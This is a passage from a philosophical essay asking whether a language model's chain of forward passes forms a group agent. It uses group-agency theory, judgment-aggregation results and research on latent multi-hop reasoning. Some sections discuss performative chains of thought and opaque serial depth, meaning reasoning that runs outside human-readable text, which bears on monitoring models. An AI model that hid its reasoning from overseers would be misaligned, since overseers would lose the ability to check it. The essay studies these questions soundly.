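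On Rovane's account, the thinking each person does in these deliberations belongs to the department, while their thoughts about their marriage or their own research belong to a different agent, slightly smaller than a human being. She calls this rational fragmentation and doesn't consider it a failing. List and Pettit reject this view. In a footnote that Rovane quotes, they call the idea that each of us contains several identities with voices of their own "little short of comic".

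The only clear exception she finds is Rousseau's general will, the common will of a political community that exists solely to secure its citizens' lives and liberty. Each citizen can pursue the community's aims as a means to their own, so nobody has to be divided. She thinks that in other cases group agency is typically the agency of one rather than of many acting together.

Rovane writes about human beings, but her account suits a chain of passes better than List and Pettit's because it doesn't require the parts to be agents. She describes the episodes in an agent's life as tracking and responding to one another, which at least resembles the way later passes use stored results. She also thinks it doesn't matter that a department must deliberate by talking while one person can do so silently. The passes in a chain are connected through both the text and the cache, and on her view neither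 connection would count against their forming an agent.

Rovane's account also changes the members from forward passes to intentional episodes. The thought "Jordan's sport uses a bigger ball than tennis does" may take a dozen tokens to write. If that thought is an intentional episode, it spreads over a dozen passes, none of which need be an episode itself. A judge who follows Rovane would therefore count thoughts, which might be much harder to count than passes, and ask what unites them.

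Rovane sets a demanding standard for that unity. She distinguishes a commitment from a tendency to behave in a certain way. Someone can be committed to answering letters promptly and still answer them late, as long as they think they ought to do better and criticise themselves for failing. A model's tendency to write consistent text therefore doesn't show that it is committed to consistency.

Rovane makes a related point about patients whose surgeons have cut the fibres connecting the brain's hemispheres. Drawing on a paper by Thomas Nagel, she notes that these patients soon regain normal coordination, and that they keep trying to coordinate even in experiments that feed different information to each hemisphere. She considers this effort automatic, and points out that animals without rational capacities have the same unity of perception and movement. Perhaps the passes in a chain also fit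 together automatically, because the same weights process the same stored results. If so, the chain could be well coordinated without having the unity that makes something an agent. How it responds to a contradiction in its own text would be better evidence of that unity than its usual fluency.

### Specialists and interpreters

The philosopher Bryce Huebner also allows that a group can have a mind that isn't derived from its members' beliefs and intentions. According to Tollefsen's review of Huebner's 2014 book *Macrocognition*, he thinks theories like List and Pettit's leave the group's mental states with no explanatory role. If the directors' beliefs already explain a board's decision, the board's own belief seems superfluous.

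Huebner's alternative is to regard a person's mind as a kind of corporation of subsystems, each of which does a limited job largely independently of the others. He explains a complex ability by breaking it into simpler and simpler tasks, until an on/off switch could do each one. In his view, a group has a mind if it has the same sort of architecture and pursues goals flexibly.

Huebner excludes groups that merely carry out the aims of a few powerful people, and cases like termite nest-building, where the result comes from simple rules that each insect follows. He also excludes groups whose members already have the same kind of capacity as the group and whose combined computation is no more sophisticated than theirs. For example, when the space shuttle Challenger exploded, traders sold shares in four companies that had helped to build and launch it, but only Morton Thiokol's shares kept falling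 all day. The writer James Surowiecki described this as the stock market judging that Thiokol was responsible. Huebner thinks the individual traders' judgements explain the fall.

Groups that avoid these exclusions must still have subsystems that are each dedicated to a particular task, with local connections that combine their results. The subsystems also need what Huebner calls a trading language, which lets them build complex representations together even though none has access to the computations inside the others. Huebner suggests that crime scene investigation teams and large physics collaborations come close to meeting these conditions, and that honeybee colonies have only minimal minds.

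Forward passes fit Huebner's structure poorly. Every pass uses the same weights and layers, so no pass is a specialist. One may retrieve a fact about Jordan while another closes a bracket, but that difference comes from the text at that point. Specialists are easier to find inside a single pass, among its attention heads and perceptron layers. Passes are also not insulated from one another, because each can read the keys and values that earlier ones stored. Tokens would make a good trading language if they were the only connection between passes. Several specialised models that send one another messages would therefore come closer to Huebner's structure than the passes of one model.

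Tollefsen instead bases group agency on interpretation. In 2002 she argued that we have every reason to regard a group as an agent if it passes the test of Dennett's intentional stance. Huebner thinks this test is too coarse to distinguish a real group mind from individual attitudes added up by a rule.

In her review, Tollefsen answers that interpreting someone involves much more than a one-off ascription. We tell a story that makes sense of what they did, and we hold them responsible for it. She suspects that investigators who tried to do this for a company, for example to establish its legal guilt, would fail if the company had no unified perspective.

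This gives a judge a way to compare a chain with a pass. An interviewer can ask a model why it rejected a method, point out that the reason conflicts with an earlier paragraph, and see whether the next answer makes sense of both. A single pass can't be interviewed this way, because it contributes at most one token and other passes handle the follow-up question. The one-token answers that Sloan collected could support only the kind of isolated attribution that Tollefsen considers inadequate. The interview therefore favours attributing any attitudes to the chain. But a model may give a fluent reason that had no influence on the earlier passes, so the interview's value depends on how well its answers can be checked.

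### What separates a group from a brain

If the members of a group agent need not be agents, it is hard to say why a person isn't a group agent made of neurons. Huebner's criteria do not help, since they also describe the individual mind. Blomberg notes in a review of Huebner's book, *Macrocognition*, that its general theory of cognition applies to human and non-human animals as well as groups. For Rovane, a group agent is an individual agent whose thoughts happen to occur in several human lives. A chain of passes does not occur in any human lives, so on her account calling it a "group" agent would add nothing to calling it an individual agent.

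List's 2021 comparison of group agents and AI systems clarifies this problem. He points out that agency can run on different hardware, which is biological in animals, electronic in robots and social in companies, so one can describe a company as an artificial intelligence that runs on people. Companies and AI systems both combine inputs from different sources, have to be rational as wholes, and revise their beliefs when new information arrives. List suggests that comparing their internal organisation might be illuminating, but he leaves this to later work.

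He also notes that a company consists of its people, so its attitudes and actions depend on theirs, whereas the people who design an AI system only cause it to exist and behave in certain ways, as parents influence their adult children. The humans usually proposed as an AI system's members are therefore outside it. Its forward passes are better candidates because what they do, together with the random draws, completely determines the text. In this respect, the passes resemble a company's directors more than the developers do. But a person's neural activity may determine their thoughts just as completely, so this kind of dependence doesn't distinguish a group from a brain.

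Someone who lets non-agents be members can accept this. The question was whether the chain has beliefs and acts on them, and if it does, it hardly matters whether we also call it a group. Rovane's account supports this reply because it applies the same standard of rational unity to a person and a department.

This reply is reasonable, but it gives up much of what makes group-agency theory useful. A board can contradict itself even when each director is consistent. A director can privately think that the company is making a mistake, and a company can harm the people who belong to it. These problems arise because both the group and its members have attitudes. If the passes have no attitudes, describing the chain as a group predicts none of these problems.

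Those who require members to be agents can therefore defend the requirement without favoring human beings. They can also point out that it excludes very little in AI. Several instances of a model that divide up a programming task are much better candidates for membership than single passes, because each can pursue a goal over many steps and respond when something goes wrong. Under this requirement we would never call a chain a group, however well its passes worked together, but the chain could still be what Pettit calls an organic agent, as an animal is.

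List's rule is that we may ascribe agency where we can't explain behaviour without it. We can decide particular cases by applying the rule to the whole and then to its parts. For example, we may need to say that a company wants to grow to explain why its board kept a plant open, and that one director believed the plant was losing money to explain why she voted for closure. We have a group agent if we need attitudes at both levels, and one agent with parts if we need them only for the whole.

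To explain a model's long proof, we may need to say that something is trying to prove a theorem and believes a certain lemma. But Beckmann and Butlin can explain how the forward pass at "plays" produces "basketball" by tracing attention heads and perceptron layers, without mentioning anything the pass wants. This contrast fits a single agent with parts better than a group of agents. The board-game move is a harder case, because we may not be able to give an equally simple mechanical account of it.

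A sceptic could say that the chain's attitudes will also become dispensable as researchers learn to trace longer computations. List would reply that a complete mechanical description doesn't make a higher-level one unnecessary. Software engineers can know that a computer moves electricity through microchips and still need to describe the program it runs. Someone who thinks that a pass has goals could reply the same way, but they would have to show that ascribing goals to the pass explains something that the circuits and the chain's own goals don't.

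## Checking for conclusions that no single pass reaches

Whether or not a single pass has goals, we need to attribute attitudes to the chain itself only if it does something that its passes can't do separately. The obvious thing to check is whether the chain reaches conclusions that no single pass reaches.

The test compares how well the model answers a question after writing out its reasoning with how well it answers the same question immediately. If it does well with written reasoning and no better than guessing without it, the chain has completed an inference that no single pass could complete from the question alone.

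A chain can reach a conclusion that no single pass could reach and still not be a group. Most people can't do long division at a glance but can do it in steps on paper, and we don't conclude that several people did it. Failing the test is more informative, because if a chain only writes out what its first pass could have answered, we have no reason to ascribe the conclusion to anything larger than that pass.

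Researchers who run such experiments mostly count passes as Sloan does. The test also works with Beckmann and Butlin's way of counting, because the limit is on how much the model can work out between one written token and the next.

### Why depth runs out

Almost all current language models are transformers, in which information can move up through the layers and from earlier positions in the text to later ones, but can't move down. Suppose a model with 80 layers works out an intermediate result in layer 60. Later positions can read that result through the cache, but only from layer 61 upwards, so they have 20 layers left in which to use it. If the calculation needs more than that, the model has to write the result as a token. The next pass takes in that token at the first layer and can use all 80 layers.

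For example, suppose a prompt contains a table that arbitrarily pairs each letter of the alphabet with another letter, and the user asks which letter you reach from K after 12 lookups, each of which needs the result of the one before. Suppose also that the model can do at most three lookups per pass.

| Pass | Letter it starts from | Lookups it makes | Letter it writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | K | K to D, D to R, R to B | B |
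| 2 | B | B to T, T to F, F to M | M |
| 3 | M | M to A, A to S, S to H | H |
| 4 | H | H to P, P to C, C to W | W |

No single pass gets from K to W. Three passes make at most nine lookups and get no further than H, so the model needs at least 12 ÷ 3 = 4 passes. In practice it would probably write out every letter and use many more.

The same pattern appears in a model that reruns its own layers before answering. *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) tested whether such a model could tell if one point in a network was reachable from another in a given number of hops. The model answered almost perfectly when it ran at least as many rounds of computation as there were hops, but did no better than chance with one fewer round than hops.

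How many steps fit into one pass depends on the calculation as well as on the model. Because the same table applies at every step, a network could work on all 26 letters at once. In the first round it could find where two lookups lead from every letter, in the second where four lead, and in the third where eight lead. Since 12 = 4 + 8, a fourth round could combine the last two results to reach W. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (2026) discusses this kind of shortcut and cites a proof that one task of tracking n changes needs only about log n layers. Anyone applying the test should therefore measure how many steps a model completes in one pass rather than infer it from the number of layers.

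In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) consider the longest series of elementary operations, each waiting for the one before, that a model can run between two points where a human could read an intermediate result, such as written tokens. For Google's Gemma 3 models, they calculate that this depth is at most 4,490 for the smallest version and 11,662 for the largest. Even adding up a list of numbers takes several operations in a row, so these figures are not counts of reasoning steps. Only about 340 of the 11,662 depend on the length of the text, so a longer prompt gives a pass much more input but hardly any more depth.

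*An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) reports that a similar measure closely tracks the number of layers and has grown slowly across open models. The paper also quotes OpenAI's chief scientist as saying that the depth of the company's current frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. It warns that the limit would disappear in architectures that feed a model's internal state back into it in place of a token. The passes of such a model could together complete a long calculation without writing any of it down.

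In 2023 and 2024, theorists proved that transformers with a chain can solve problems that no single pass can. He, Fan and colleagues (2026) prove in *Ceiling of a Task* that, however a transformer was trained, if it runs only a fixed number of times, its accuracy cannot exceed a ceiling that depends on the task. For some tasks, that ceiling is no better than guessing. The proof concerns what happens as problems get longer, so getting a figure for a particular model and a dozen lookups takes an experiment.

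### What models manage without writing

The shortest questions that need dependent steps have two hops. Yang, Kassner and colleagues, in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, ask, for example, which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The model has to find the year, 1984, and then the host. A correct immediate answer doesn't show that one pass did both, because the model may have seen her name and "United States" in the same document or guessed a frequent host. Yang and colleagues therefore left out questions whose starting point and answer might have appeared together in the training data.

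This precaution matters because, according to *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), memorised answers explain much of models' success on such questions, though not all of it. Models failed to combine two invented facts in one pass, but could succeed when one was a natural fact. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) similarly reports that models fail if the second hop lies outside their training distribution, even though they know each fact separately. In these cases the weights hold both premises, but no single pass combines them. Once the model has written the answer to the first hop, later passes only have to answer a one-hop question.

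Training can increase the number of hops a model can complete in a single pass. In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch on questions with two, three and four hops. The models learned to do this, but the number of layers they needed grew linearly with the number of hops, and the amount of training data they needed grew exponentially.

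*The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) uses a task that rules out most shortcuts. The prompt describes a star-shaped network with several branches of equal length from a centre. It names the end of one branch, and the model must name the first point on that branch. Since all the branches look alike near the centre, the model has to trace the right one back from its end. Xu and colleagues trained each model on a single branch length and gave it feedback only on the final answer.

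A transformer with eight layers learned to trace three steps. Qwen 3 32B and GPT-4o reached five. GPT-5.4, which outsiders can't fine-tune, reached five with its reasoning switched off and seven when the prompt included worked examples. These figures are generous, because a number of steps counted if the model clearly beat guessing for at least one number of branches. Models trained to write out the tracing solved 20 steps, the most that Xu and colleagues tried, after only 20 training updates.

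The low limit on steps per pass seems to come more from the training than from the model itself. Xu and colleagues point to earlier work in which even small models traced at least 15 steps in one pass after training on short problems as well as long ones. *Can Latent Reasoning Drive LLM Outputs Without a Trace?* (2026) describes a similar gain on star-shaped networks. Models trained with an added component that predicted each intermediate step solved several times more steps than after ordinary fine-tuning, and still wrote only the answer.

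The test concerns what passes with a particular model's weights can do, because the proposed members are the passes of that model. So "no single pass could do it" can be true even if a different training method might produce passes that can. Similarly, a board's discussion can be necessary because none of its present directors knows enough to decide alone, even if a better-educated director could have.

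The stipulated figure of three lookups per pass is similar to a result from a real model. *SanSi* (2026) tested the small model Qwen3.5-4B on puzzles in which each person states that another tells the truth or lies, and the model must decide whether the last one is truthful. After training, the model could handle three dependent steps in a single pass with at least 75% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. It reached the same depth on a task about swapping objects.

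The experiment by He and colleagues is even closer to the table of letters. They gave models an object's starting orientation, a list of rotations, and a table showing where each rotation takes each orientation. The models had to name the final orientation from 60 possibilities. With a full chain, Qwen3-32B was right 62% of the time after four rotations and 29% after eight. Without a chain, or with meaningless filler in its place, no Qwen3 model scored above 3% on a list of any length, and guessing gives 1.7%. The result clearly meets the test, although the chain was unreliable.

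By contrast, the small four-layer transformers that He and colleagues trained on the same mathematical problem, with a correction at every position, tracked about 30 rotations in one pass, and eight-layer ones tracked about 110. A network can handle more than one rotation per layer because it can combine neighbouring rotations in parallel before it has the starting orientation, much as it could square the table of letters.

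Ordinary mathematics mixes steps that a single pass can handle with steps that it can't. In one study, He and colleagues let four open reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters finish their chains on the benchmark MATH-500, then replaced the chains with filler. Accuracy fell by 52 to 60 percentage points, to between 13% and 33%. On the harder AIME 2024 competition problems, Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell by 82 points. Larger models solved more problems without a chain, but the share of problems that depended on the chain stayed about the same.

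Stronger models do surprisingly well without writing out their working. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, assembled 907 mostly easy competition maths problems. One is to find the product of m and n, given that a, b, m and n are integers and (x² + 3x + 6)(x² + ax + b) = x⁴ + mx² + n. The x³ terms cancel only if a is −3. The x terms then cancel only if b is 6, which makes m equal to 3, n equal to 36 and the product 108. When the prompt repeated the problem, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 answered correctly without writing any of these steps. It answered 45% of the 907 problems correctly when answering immediately, and 51% when the prompt also contained filler such as a row of numbers.

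The filler result is awkward for a theory of groups. On Beckmann and Butlin's count, each filler token adds a pass, so the extra passes helped without contributing any written reasoning. He et al. explain that filler lets a model do more work in parallel, which helps if parts of a problem are independent. It doesn't add depth, so it couldn't replace the written letters in the lookup example. A judge who finds that a model does better with more passes should therefore check whether it does equally well when the extra passes process only filler.

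Written steps can also help when depth isn't the problem. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *On the Cost and Benefit of Chain of Thought*, consider a model that has learned only single-digit products, multiplication by ten, and addition. It can still compute 7 × 26 by writing 7 × 2 = 14, then 14 × 10 = 140, then 7 × 6 = 42, then 140 + 42 = 182. The same procedure can produce errors that no direct answer would. If one step gives 43 instead of 42, a later pass that adds correctly still writes 183. Zhang and colleagues show that, depending on the problem and the model, such errors can stay bounded, grow in proportion to the number of steps, or grow exponentially.

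### Answers that exist before the reasoning

A model may write a chain that it doesn't need. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, looked for such cases in two large open reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, using two multiple-choice tests. MMLU-Redux covers general knowledge and depends mostly on recall, while GPQA-Diamond has graduate-level science questions that often need several steps.

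Researchers tried to predict a model's final answer from partial chains in three ways. They trained a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations. They cut the chain off and made the model choose an option immediately. They also asked a second language model, which saw only the text, whether the first had settled on an answer.

On MMLU-Redux, the probe and the forced answer were both accurate from the start of the chain, long before the second model could predict the answer from the text. Boppana and colleagues call this performative reasoning. They measure it as the difference between the rates at which the probe's accuracy and the second model's accuracy rise over the chain, so a value near zero means the two rise together. For DeepSeek-R1, the value was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS, it was 0.435 and 0.227. Stopping the models once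 the probe was confident saved up to 80% of the tokens on MMLU-Redux and 30% on GPQA-Diamond, at similar accuracy.

For many recall questions, the chain probably fails the test, and the later passes mostly write out a settled answer. Harder questions give a different result, at least for DeepSeek-R1. When He and colleagues cut Qwen3-32B's chains short on AIME 2024, they found something similar. The model was right 13% of the time with the first quarter of a chain, 33% with half and 60% with three quarters. The kept text already stated the answer in 16%, 38% and 68% of cases, so there was little sign that the model had answers missing from the text.

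A probe can mislead by picking up a tentative answer that the model would have abandoned, or by computing part of the answer itself, since Boppana and colleagues trained it to predict the answer. Simple probes that read the activations at one position did little better than chance, while the successful ones pooled activations from the whole chain so far. An early answer may therefore be spread over what several passes have stored, and not fully present at any one position. But a later pass could pool the stored results in the same way, so this doesn't show that no single pass could reach the answer.

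*LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (Wang, 2026), a position paper, raises a broader challenge. It compares three accounts of why chains help. The reasoning might take place in the visible text, or in the sequence of the model's hidden states, which the text only partly reflects, or the benefit might come simply from more computation of any kind. Wang favours the hidden states as a working assumption. The evidence includes studies in which internal states indicate whether an answer will be correct before the text does, and studies in which adjusting a few internal features improves reasoning without a written chain.

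Wang grants that many of these experiments change several things at once, and that visible text can be essential when a task forces the model to write out its steps. Wang writes that the assumption would weaken if editing the text repeatedly changed answers more than editing hidden states did in experiments that hold computation constant, or if extra computation alone reproduced the gains.

Wang's thesis could be true without any single pass doing the reasoning, because Wang allows the relevant hidden states to be spread over many positions in the text, and therefore over many passes. The thesis is a problem for the view that the chain's reasoning is its words, but much less of a problem for the view that the reasoning lies in the passes and everything that connects them. In a standard transformer, a hidden process that needs more layers than the model has must still go through a written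 token, as the lookups do.

### What the last pass holds

Even if a chain passes the test, one of its passes writes the answer. In the lookup example, the fourth pass writes W. It can read the question, the table, and the letters B, M and H, so it has what it needs to represent that 12 lookups from K lead to W. If holding a conclusion only requires a state that represents it and guides the output, the fourth pass holds this conclusion, and the chain has no belief that all its passes lack. Similarly, an analyst who reads her colleagues' reports and writes the company's summary may believe everything the company concludes.

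Results from He and colleagues strengthen this objection. They prove that whenever a reasoning model gets an answer right, a computation as shallow as one pass could have read that answer from the question and the finished chain. The last pass does no long calculation and doesn't need one to reach the answer.

A pass may contain the conclusion without having drawn it from the premises. The philosopher Paul Boghossian argues that inference must meet a "taking condition", which requires a person to take the premises to support the conclusion and to draw the conclusion because of that. Suppose Ana believes that the library closes on Mondays and that today is Monday, and a knock on the head makes her believe that the library is closed. She has all the right beliefs, but she hasn't inferred the last one from the others. Boghossian had human thinkers in mind, so applying his condition to forward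 passes extends it.

The fourth pass might conclude that H leads to W, since it made those three lookups itself. For the rest of the route from K, it relies on letters that earlier passes wrote, much as someone might rely on a colleague's figures. No pass made all 12 lookups, so if anything derived W from K and the table, the chain did.

He and colleagues found that shuffling the sentences of a finished chain changed accuracy by at most 4.5 percentage points. Shuffling the tokens lowered accuracy as much as deleting the chain, even though the answer still appeared in 33% to 45% of the shuffled texts. They argue that the answering pass only has to find the sentence that states the answer. If so, it accepts that answer without checking it and makes little use of the argument's order.

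But the last pass can do better by checking the chain, which is easier than producing it because the intermediate results are already there. Once the text contains B, M and H, a single pass can check at the same time that K leads to B, B to M, M to H and H to W. He and colleagues make this point about models that grade reasoning in one pass, and add that it fails if the chain leaves out steps that take long calculation to fill in. So when every small step is written out, the network's depth doesn't prevent the last pass from taking the premises to support the conclusion. The sentence-shuffling result can't settle whether real passes do this, since a pass that checked each link separately would also survive the shuffle. A better experiment would be to corrupt an early step, leave the stated answer unchanged, and see whether the model still gives that answer.

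It is also hard to say what taking is. If it is a further belief that the premises support the conclusion, that belief looks like another premise. The reasoner then needs to take the enlarged set of premises to support the conclusion, and so on. Lewis Carroll raised this difficulty in 1895 in a dialogue where a tortoise accepts an argument's premises but keeps asking Achilles to write down the rule of inference as another premise. Two weaker accounts of taking avoid the regress, and they give different results for a chain of forward passes.

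One account drops the condition and requires only that the premises bring about the conclusion through a process that responds to their meaning. The chain meets this requirement easily, because each pass would have written a different letter if the table had paired K with a different one. Each pass also makes a short inference of its own, but only the chain infers W from K. However, four pocket calculators wired in a row would also infer in this sense. The account identifies where the inference took place but gives no reason to think that anything there has beliefs.

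The other account treats taking as a readiness to defend the conclusion by citing the premises, and to give it up if they turn out not to support it. This is much closer to what we expect of an agent. A single pass can hardly meet this condition, because it ends before anyone can question it. A later pass can withdraw W when the user points out that the table pairs H with Q, because it shares the earlier passes' weights and receives the stored text. The readiness is therefore better ascribed to the virtual instance, the model as it runs on this conversation, than to any one pass.

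Even the words that express taking are spread over several passes. When a model writes "H leads to W, so the answer is W", the pass that writes "so" runs before the conclusion is written, and the pass that writes the final W runs after "so" is already in the text. Either pass might represent the whole step internally, and in a sentence this short, one probably does. That is much less likely in a proof that runs to thousands of tokens with gaps between its steps.

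The belief that the answer is W could belong to a single pass, because the last pass can have it. The belief in W as derived from K is a better candidate for an attitude that only the chain could have, provided that no pass has rechecked the route. Attitudes that take time are the strongest candidates. A chain writing a proof may assume that the square root of 2 is a fraction, work with that assumption for 300 tokens, and drop it when it leads to a contradiction. A single pass could represent that this had happened, but it couldn't do it itself. The same goes for changing one's mind, which requires holding one view and later another. Boppana and colleagues found that backtracking appears almost only in responses where the probe's reading also shifts sharply, so at least some written changes of mind seem to accompany internal ones.

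None of these attitudes requires more than one thinker. A mathematician who reaches the last line of a long proof usually can't hold the whole argument in mind at once, so she relies on her notes or on her memory of having checked the earlier lines. We still say that she proved the theorem, and we don't treat her earlier and later selves as a group. Because a single pass has limited depth, we have good reason to ascribe some conclusions to the chain. But to call the chain a group, we would also need to find several sets of attitudes in it that need combining.

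## Looking for a procedure that combines the members' attitudes

A board needs a procedure that turns its directors' separate opinions into one company position, usually a majority vote. List and Pettit call such a procedure an aggregation function. It takes each member's judgment on each question and returns the group's judgments. Finding one that keeps the group rational is surprisingly difficult, and much of the argument that groups have minds of their own comes from that difficulty. If a chain of passes works like a committee, something in the chain should serve as its aggregation function.

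### Three judges and a contract

*Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) starts from an example in legal scholarship. Three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. The law makes her liable only if there was a valid contract (p) and her behaviour breached it (q), so the verdict on liability is a verdict on "p and q".

| | p: valid contract | q: breach | p and q: liable |
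|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | yes | yes | yes |
| Judge B | yes | no | no |
| Judge C | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each judge is consistent, but if the court takes a majority vote on every question, it holds that the contract was valid, that the defendant breached it, and that she isn't liable. A and B make up the majority for p, A and C make up the majority for q, and only A belongs to both.

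Lawyers call this the doctrinal paradox, and List and Pettit call the general problem the discursive dilemma. *Logics for modelling collective attitudes* (2017) traces the paradox to *Arizona v. Fulminante*, in which the US Supreme Court had to decide whether a defendant's confession was coerced and whether it affected the outcome of his trial. *The Smoothed Likelihood of Doctrinal Paradox* (2021) calls its practical importance unclear. If three judges answered p and q by tossing fair coins, the paradox would occur in 6 of the 64 combinations, or about 9% of the time.

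The court can avoid contradicting itself by voting on fewer questions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation* distinguishes two ways to do this. In the premise-based procedure, the judges vote on p and q, and the verdict follows by logic. In the conclusion-based procedure, they vote only on the verdict. In this case, the defendant loses under the first and wins under the second.

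In List and Pettit's other, more extreme example, three employees who own their company must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They agree to do so only if the danger is serious, the guard works and the loss of pay is bearable. Each employee doubts a different one of these premises, so all three oppose the sacrifice. But each premise has a two-to-one majority, so a group that votes on the premises will make a sacrifice that every member opposes. This is the clearest reason to say that a group can have an attitude of its own.

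### Why no voting rule solves the problem

Replacing majority voting with some other rule doesn't get rid of the problem. List and Pettit prove that no aggregation function can satisfy three modest conditions and always produce a rational set of judgements, even if every member is perfectly rational. A rational set is complete, meaning that it includes each proposition or its negation. It is consistent, so it never includes both. And it is deductively closed, so it includes whatever follows from the propositions already in it. The three conditions are:

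- **Universal domain.** The rule gives a result for every combination of rational views that the members might hold.
- **Anonymity.** The result depends on which views the members hold, and swapping two members' views makes no difference.
- **Systematicity.** The rule treats all propositions alike. If exactly the same members accept two propositions, the group accepts both or neither.

The example of the three judges shows why the conditions conflict. Two judges accept p, two accept q, and two (B and C) accept "not both p and q". Anonymity means that it doesn't matter which two judges accept a proposition, and systematicity means that the same rule applies to every proposition. The court must therefore accept all three propositions or none of them. If it accepts all three, it contradicts itself. If it accepts none, completeness requires it to accept "p and q", which implies p, and it has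 already declined to accept p. Universal domain requires the court to handle this combination of views.

The argument extends to five judges, seven and so on by adding pairs in which one judge accepts both p and q and the other rejects both. Each pair adds one vote for each of the three propositions. If the number of judges is even, they can split evenly between "p and q" and its negation, so the court must again accept both or neither.

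Real groups manage by giving up one of the conditions. A group that votes only on the premises and infers the conclusion from them violates systematicity, which List and Pettit admit is the most controversial condition. Its members also have to agree on which propositions are the premises. For example, an employee who is certain that the sacrifice is a bad idea may reason backwards from that and conclude that the danger can't be serious.

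A group can give up anonymity by letting one person decide, either always or only when the votes conflict. It can instead give up universal domain and rely on its members to have views that fit together, perhaps after discussion. *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions* (List, 2002) shows that majority voting gives an odd-numbered group consistent results if its members can stand in a line so that, on every proposition, all those in favour are on one side of all those against. The majority then always agrees with the person in the middle. Judges A, B and C can't form such a line, because each of them is alone on one of the three questions, so all three would have to stand at an end.

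A group can also leave some questions undecided. With three propositions, requiring more than two-thirds of the votes to accept one guarantees consistency, but our court would then accept neither p nor q. Finally, a group could tolerate contradictions or ignore the implications of its judgements, but List and Pettit think such judgements could hardly guide action.

### Passes in place of judges

*Beyond Personhood* (2024) applies List and Pettit's definition of an agent to AI systems and notes that many seem to qualify immediately. Treating the passes inside one system as members whose judgements need combining is a further step, and problems arise as soon as one tries to enter the passes as rows in the table.

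Suppose a model writes: "The contract was valid. She breached it. So she is liable." Some passes settle whether the contract was valid (p), others settle whether she breached it (q), and others write the verdict, so most of the table of judgements is blank. Each pass predicts the next token of a different text, one token longer than the text before it, whereas an aggregation function needs several members' judgements on the same propositions.

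An experimenter could fill in the blanks by cutting the chain off at many points, as Boppana and colleagues did with multiple-choice questions, and making the model answer separately about p, q and liability each time. This would produce a full table, but its rows would be like one judge's opinions at different times rather than several judges' opinions. The chain also doesn't use any rule that counts the rows. If the model would have said "not liable" at 40 early points and "liable" at the last five, we would expect its final answer to be "liable".

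List and Pettit's theorem doesn't require members to judge independently, and the employees in their example vote after discussing the matter, so the passes' lack of independence doesn't rule them out as committee members. Independence affects how much evidence the votes provide. The more serious problem is that passes, unlike directors, have no lasting opinions for a procedure to overrule, since the pass that wrote "valid" has finished by the time anything contradicts it.

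A chain is more like a court that assigns each question to one judge. This violates anonymity and doesn't guarantee consistency. If A decides whether the contract was valid, C decides whether there was a breach and B decides liability, the court still answers yes, yes and no. It avoids the contradiction only if B accepts what A and C have decided and derives the verdict from those decisions. A chain often does something similar, because the pass that writes the verdict can read the earlier sentences. It then resembles the premise-based procedure, except that the order in which it settles the premises has an effect. But a single judge who decides the points one by one on a notepad follows the same procedure.

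A model can also produce the court's contradiction without any committee. Suppose a user asks about p, q and "p and q" in three separate conversations and receives the answers yes, yes and no, as in the bottom row of the table. A model that gives p and q a probability of 60% each and treats them as independent should give "p and q" a probability of 0.6 × 0.6 = 36%. At temperature zero, it picks the likelier answer each time, so it answers yes, yes and no even though its probabilities are coherent. The contradiction comes from rounding degrees of confidence to yes or no. List and Pettit set degrees of confidence aside as a separate problem, so their theorem doesn't show that such answers come from a group.

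### Attention and the sampler

Two parts of the machinery might seem to combine the passes' contributions. One is attention. At each position, a head computes a weighted average of the stored values:

result = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₜvₜ

Here v₁ to vₜ are the values stored at positions 1 to t. The weights a₁ to aₜ reflect how well each key matches the query, and they add up to 1. The values are combined like votes at a shareholders' meeting, where some votes count for more than others.

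But attention is much more like someone consulting her notes and relying on the relevant ones than like a vote. The values don't answer a common question, since in the sentence about Michael Jordan some hold a name and others a fact. The current position also determines the weights, which differ from head to head and change with the next token. Because each position sets the weights for the others and uses the result only for its own computation, the procedure doesn't produce a collective decision.

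This is even clearer in the simplified transformers that theorists often study. Rizvi-Martel, Bhattamishra and colleagues (2026), in *Benefits and Limitations of Communication in Multi-Agent Reasoning*, assume that each head reads only the position that matches best. Such a head looks up one position and can't count across several.

The other candidate is the sampler, which turns one pass's graded output into a definite token. It doesn't reconcile one member's view with another's. Picking "basketball" when it is by far the most probable token looks like declaring the winner of an election, and random sampling looks like drawing one ballot from a hat, but the resemblance is superficial because all the "ballots" come from the same pass.

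Through an unlucky draw, the sampler can produce text that no pass favoured, such as "baseball". The employees also end up with a sacrifice that none of them wants, but their result follows from their own views on the premises.

Attention could be part of a real vote if the text contained several answers to the same problem. Suppose a model solves a problem three times in one chain and gets 108, 108 and 96. Later passes can read all three answers and write "108". The chain would then have an aggregation function, but it would combine the answers from whole attempts, each hundreds of passes long, rather than the attitudes of single passes.

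### Committees of whole chains

Developers often arrange such votes outside the chain. In a method called self-consistency, they run the model on the same question many times, and a separate routine counts the final answers and returns the most common one. Unlike the passes within a chain, these chains all answer the same question, and each reaches its answer without reading the others.

If each of five chains has a 60% chance of being right and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 68% of the time. The chains share weights, though, so a flaw in the model's handling of contract law may produce the same wrong answer in all five.

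The discursive dilemma applies to this arrangement. Counting final answers is a conclusion-based procedure. If three chains answer as A, B and C do, the developer will get "not liable", whereas taking the majority answers to p and q and deriving the verdict from them would give "liable". The developer therefore has to choose between following the chains' verdicts and following their reasons.

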